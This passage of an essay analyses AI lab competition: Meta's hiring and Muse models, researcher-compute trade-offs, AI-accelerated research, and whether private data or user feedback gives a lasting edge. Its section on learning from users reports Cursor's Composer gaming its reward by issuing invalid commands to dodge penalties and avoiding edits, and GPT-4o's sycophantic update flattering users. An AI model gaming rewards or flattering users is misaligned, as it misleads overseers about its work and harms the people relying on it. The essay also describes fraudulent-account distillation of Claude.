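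In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, also joined. Zuckerberg had reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Murati's startup, Thinking Machines. A memo he sent to staff at the end of June named 11 other recruits, including seven from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI, became the lab's chief scientist.

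The investment and the names are well established, but the pay is not. Patel and colleagues put the usual offer at $200 million to $300 million over four years, and write that leaders at OpenAI turned down offers of $1 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people were getting offers that large, and that these weren't simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the $100 million bonus "fake news" in his own case. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines up to $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called the report inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first and joined Meta a few months later. Several outlets independently reported packages above $100 million, so some probably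 existed, but it is unclear how much of the money was guaranteed.

Even the high pay figures are small next to Meta's spending on infrastructure. Fifty researchers at $200 million each over four years would cost $2.5 billion a year, while Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion. A company spending that much on data centers could reasonably pay a few percent more for researchers who use them well.

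At least two of Meta's recruits from OpenAI went back within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new group that trains its largest models. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's research lab in 2013, left around the end of the year to start his own company.

### What Meta got for it

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the new lab's first model on April 8, 2026, about nine months after the hiring campaign. Version 1.1 followed on July 9, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported major gains in coding and tool use. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Two Claude models scored higher, although the Muse Spark version tested was available only to Meta's partners.

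Meta released its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that it scored 56 on the same index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests, so the ranks are more informative than the change in scores. GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's index that month, so Meta's position also depends on which index is used. In November Meta added a small model, Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that it matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

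Meta therefore went from an embarrassing failure to somewhere near the front in about a year and a half. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the new researchers, because Meta changed almost everything else at the same time. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data center. *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better results on unfamiliar tasks to "larger, stronger base models," which suggests that compute was a large part of the improvement. Meta also rebuilt its training software, reorganized the division and brought in Scale's expertise in data and testing, and it had more than a year to learn from other labs' progress. Nobody can observe what the old team would have done with the same chips and time.

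Llama 4 is more informative than the Muse models. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek in early 2025 but still lost the lead in open models to DeepSeek, so a large fleet of chips isn't enough without people who can use it. The Muse models suggest that a rich company can fix that weakness fairly quickly by hiring, but they don't show that hiring can put it in first place.

### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

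A lab with fewer chips could try to make up for them with more or better researchers. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. In the version Whitfill and Wu use, research output *F* depends on research compute *K* and labor *L*:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, *K*, relative to labor, *L*. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

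Suppose the weights are equal, and a lab with 100 units of each input doubles its labor. The two extremes give:

- Perfect substitutes (σ is infinite): output is the average of 100 and 200, or 150.
- Perfect complements (σ = 0): output is the smaller of 100 and 200, so it stays at 100.

With perfect complements, the extra researchers have no chips to test their ideas on. The elasticity matters much more when the change in labor is large:

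| Elasticity (σ) | Output with twice the labor | Output with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 198 |
| 1 | 141 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 147 | about 3,500 |
| Infinite | 150 | 5,050 |

Below 1, output has a ceiling however much labor the lab adds. At 0.5, for example, it can never exceed 200.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over that period. If labs can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee, so the size of the response can be used to estimate σ. The first estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are good substitutes.

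For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. As models grow, each of these experiments takes more compute, so the same chips allow fewer of them. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

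Which of the two estimates to believe depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If they do, a clever team can find better methods with few chips. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A team that ran only small tests would have badly underestimated that advantage.

Neither estimate is solid. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different but stable ratio would do little harm, but they acknowledge that if the ratio changed, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when compute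 prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

This uncertainty matters less for ordinary hiring than it might seem. In the example, a lab that doubles its research staff gains at most 50%, and it would struggle to find that many good people. No lab can hire 100 times as many researchers, but a lab might be able to run that many AI systems.

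### AI systems as researchers

Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, a lab can turn compute into labor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total labor is the human staff plus the number of AI copies the lab can run. If each copy needs the equivalent of ten H100s, a lab that sets aside the equivalent of 100,000 H100s adds 10,000 researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. A lab with more compute would then have more labor too, and a rival could no longer make up the difference by recruiting.

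Current AI systems can do only part of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run speeds up the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number left for people. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit overall progress, and the few people who do them well may become more valuable. One such task may be deciding which experiments deserve a large share of the chips.

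OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents heavily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that their usage, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. The dollar value also reflects how much work the agents do, and much of that work may add little to research.

The best evidence about results comes from Anthropic, where the evaluator METR sent a small team for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is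 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help competitors speed up their own work, so it evidently thinks rivals could gain some of its advantage by reading them.

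METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that compute for experiments may explain a good deal of it. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a fixed number of chips, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double its pace. If its compute for experiments also doubles, it needs only twice the labor. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that counting the added compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

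Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is only weak evidence that AI labor can replace compute, because Anthropic was also adding compute quickly, and a shortage of chips for experiments would be much easier to see at a lab that had stopped adding them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help to build their successors. This would require the leader's AI researchers to be better or more numerous than its rivals'. METR studied only one company, and OpenAI's researchers are also using agents heavily, so if both labs have doubled their pace, neither has gained on the other.

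## Whether private data and user feedback give a lasting advantage

OpenAI and Anthropic can both rent chips, hire researchers and run AI agents, so none of these is likely to keep one ahead of the other for long. Data could be different, because a company may have records that nobody else has. Investors use the word "moat" for an advantage that rivals can't readily buy or copy. Some kinds of training data are much closer to being one than others:

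| Kind of data | How a rival could get it |
|---|---|
| Public web text | Collect it with a web crawler or download a free collection |
| Licensed archives | Pay the owner, unless the license is exclusive |
| Expert-made tasks | Order similar ones from the same suppliers |
| Records of people at work | Record its own staff or pay other companies to record theirs |
| Users' conversations and ratings | Attract users of its own |
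| Other models' outputs | Query the models, although labs' terms usually forbid training a competitor on the answers |

Data licenses often aren't exclusive. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later. Even owning a source may not keep competitors out. Google owns YouTube, but Patel and colleagues write that all the leading labs except Meta, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, use YouTube data.

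### Better data as software progress

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data. Millidge compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 is far more capable, though the two models have almost the same architecture and training setup. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic (machine-generated) math, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that the essay relies on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence.

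Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds the argument partly convincing. At Ho's central estimate of software progress, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their algorithms don't look different enough to explain that gap. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, shows how much compute the choice of data can save. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The example is old, and the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho also doubts that data explains all the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

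Millidge proposed a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports such an experiment, using public designs and data collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. These estimates are rough, since multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

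The result may not hold for frontier models, since the largest runs in the experiment used a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do. Small runs also can't show how better designs make huge training runs possible, which is much of their value. Every dataset in the experiment was public. Better data clearly improves models, but data that any lab can download gives a lab an advantage only if it filters the data better than others do.

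### How a practice task is made

Labs increasingly pay for data that isn't on the web, especially tasks for reinforcement learning. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a way of checking the result. Suppose a lab wants its model to do accounting:

1. An accountant chooses a task, such as finding an error in a company's books.
2. Engineers build a working copy of the software and files. Some environments reproduce websites such as Amazon or Airbnb almost exactly.
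3. They write a verifier, which decides how well an attempt went. For code, this can be a set of automatic tests. A written report usually needs a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a person or another model applies.
4. They run the current model on the task many times and adjust the difficulty.
5. In training, the model attempts the task repeatedly, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

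Task difficulty matters because common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task. If a model makes eight attempts and each has an even chance of success, there is a 99% chance of getting both a success and a failure to compare. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, that figure falls to about 8%, and in the remaining cases the model learns nothing. Tasks that are too easy have the same problem, so labs need harder ones as their models improve.

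These tasks are expensive to make. According to Kan and colleagues, the startup Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, or nearly $8,000 in pay per task. Frontier labs pay $5,000 or more for a decent coding task. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, logged 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time workers. At around $100 an hour, that would cost about $250 million, roughly a fortieth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the following quarter. Any leading lab could therefore afford a great many of these tasks.

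Realistic tasks are harder to buy, because experts who have to invent difficult tasks often produce contrived ones. Kan and colleagues cite a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, that asks for an itinerary and supplies more than a thousand words of instructions. In a real office, the hard part would be finding those details in emails, messages and websites. Recordings of people doing their ordinary jobs avoid this problem. Given thousands of recordings of roughly the same task, a language model can also draft most of the grading rubric, leaving a person to check it and set the weights.

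People in the industry disagree about how much such tasks can achieve. Kan and colleagues quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who said in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data. The article's author discloses that Douglas is a roommate. Millidge draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same spending, arguing that if experts have to cover every skill with examples, the models still lack the general ability to learn that AGI would need. In that case, the lab with the best tasks might sell the most useful office software without being closest to AGI.

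### Meta's attempt to produce its own

Meta could record the work of its tens of thousands of office workers. In April 2026 it told them that a program called the Model Capability Initiative would log their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Kan and colleagues report that Meta was also tracking screens, and they call such recordings some of the most valuable data in the world.

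Staff could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. In early June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data, including private conversations. Meta had paused the program by June 22 (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*), and it was still suspended in September. Kan and colleagues nevertheless described the recordings as a current advantage on July 9.

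In late May, Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to make RL tasks full-time, by Kan and colleagues' count. They belong to a new division, Applied AI, which has 6,500 staff in total, according to Stan's *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that Meta's employees were much more capable than outside contractors. But many in the unit resented the work. They called themselves draftees because they had to join the unit or leave the company, according to IT之家's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), which summarizes a Wired investigation. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Meta later let some of them look for other jobs inside the company.

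Kan and colleagues think that Meta's engineers probably produce better tasks than Mercor's contractors. The engineers may be more skilled, but those who dislike the work may do it badly or quit. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) accuses the company's leaders of wrecking a successful engineering culture, so Meta may be losing talent as it gains data. Its Muse models improved during 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the new tasks helped, and Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

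### Learning from users

A popular product could give a lab better data than any supplier could sell it. Users show which answers work, the lab trains on their reactions, and the improved model attracts more users. If this feedback loop is strong enough, a small early lead grows by itself.

The code editor Cursor has published one of the clearest examples. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on what users accept and reject. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

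0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That means users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

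This method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how users would respond to what the new one does. Cursor takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data on it. A rival with a stockpile of old logs but no live users couldn't get the same benefit.

Cursor also applies live feedback to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that its edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, but a company that can release a new version every five hours might accumulate many of them. Composer also learned to avoid penalties without writing better code. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command,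 so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

Feedback can make a model worse even when users like the result. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Collecting ratings from far more users would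 have measured the same preference more precisely without correcting it.

Labs also can't train on everything that passes through their products. Under their terms in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. By default, neither trained on data from business customers or from developers who built products on its models. Those customers do much of the professional work that would be most useful for training agents.

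### What rivals can buy or copy

Suppliers of expert-made tasks have good reason to sell to several labs, and a lab that loses one supplier can use another. After Meta invested in Scale AI, OpenAI wound down its work with Scale and relied on Scale's competitors. Kan and colleagues say that Anthropic has bought coding data more aggressively than any other lab, and consider this an important reason for its strength in programming. If so, part of Anthropic's lead came from buying data early that other labs could also have bought.

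Rivals can also gain some of the benefit of private data by distilling the models trained on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as an RL verifier. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

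Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It also acknowledges that labs commonly and legitimately distill their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a longer argument about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The statement doesn't estimate how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total about 0.3 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. Post-training needs far less text than pretraining, so even that amount could have helped. But large-scale copying still requires advanced chips, as Anthropic points out, and open models have not caught up with frontier models.

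The companies with the most users haven't always had the best models. More than two billion people a day were using Meta's apps when Llama 4 disappointed its users. ChatGPT has long had a far larger audience than Claude, but Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. However, these comparisons are based on the number of users, not the amount of useful feedback they provide. A lab can learn more about fixing software bugs from a smaller number of programmers, who can show it exactly which fixes worked, than from a billion people scrolling through photos.

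### Records of long agent tasks

Records of agents doing real work are therefore the data most likely to give a lab a lasting advantage. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. As agents work for hours without supervision, users will respond less often, but each response will be more informative because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. A competitor can pay experts to write a thousand tasks, but it can't easily buy records of customers' own projects that show what they asked for, where they stepped in and whether they kept the work.

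Companies other than AI labs also have such records. Cursor built Composer on an open-source model and then adapted it to the way people use its editor, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding agents. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A company can apparently get close to the frontier in one kind of work without pretraining a frontier model, although these scores don't show how much user data contributed.

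The records also lose value quickly. Kan and colleagues note that a good coding task in July 2026 would have the model direct several other agents, which wasn't a way of working seven months earlier. A lab that lost its customers would soon be left with outdated records, so its advantage would last only as long as its product stayed popular.

No public experiment measures how much customer records improve a frontier model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lists the value of new, high-quality data as an open question for both pretraining and post-training. A lab could answer it by training the same model with and without its customers' records, but if it published the result, competitors would learn how much to spend on getting their own.
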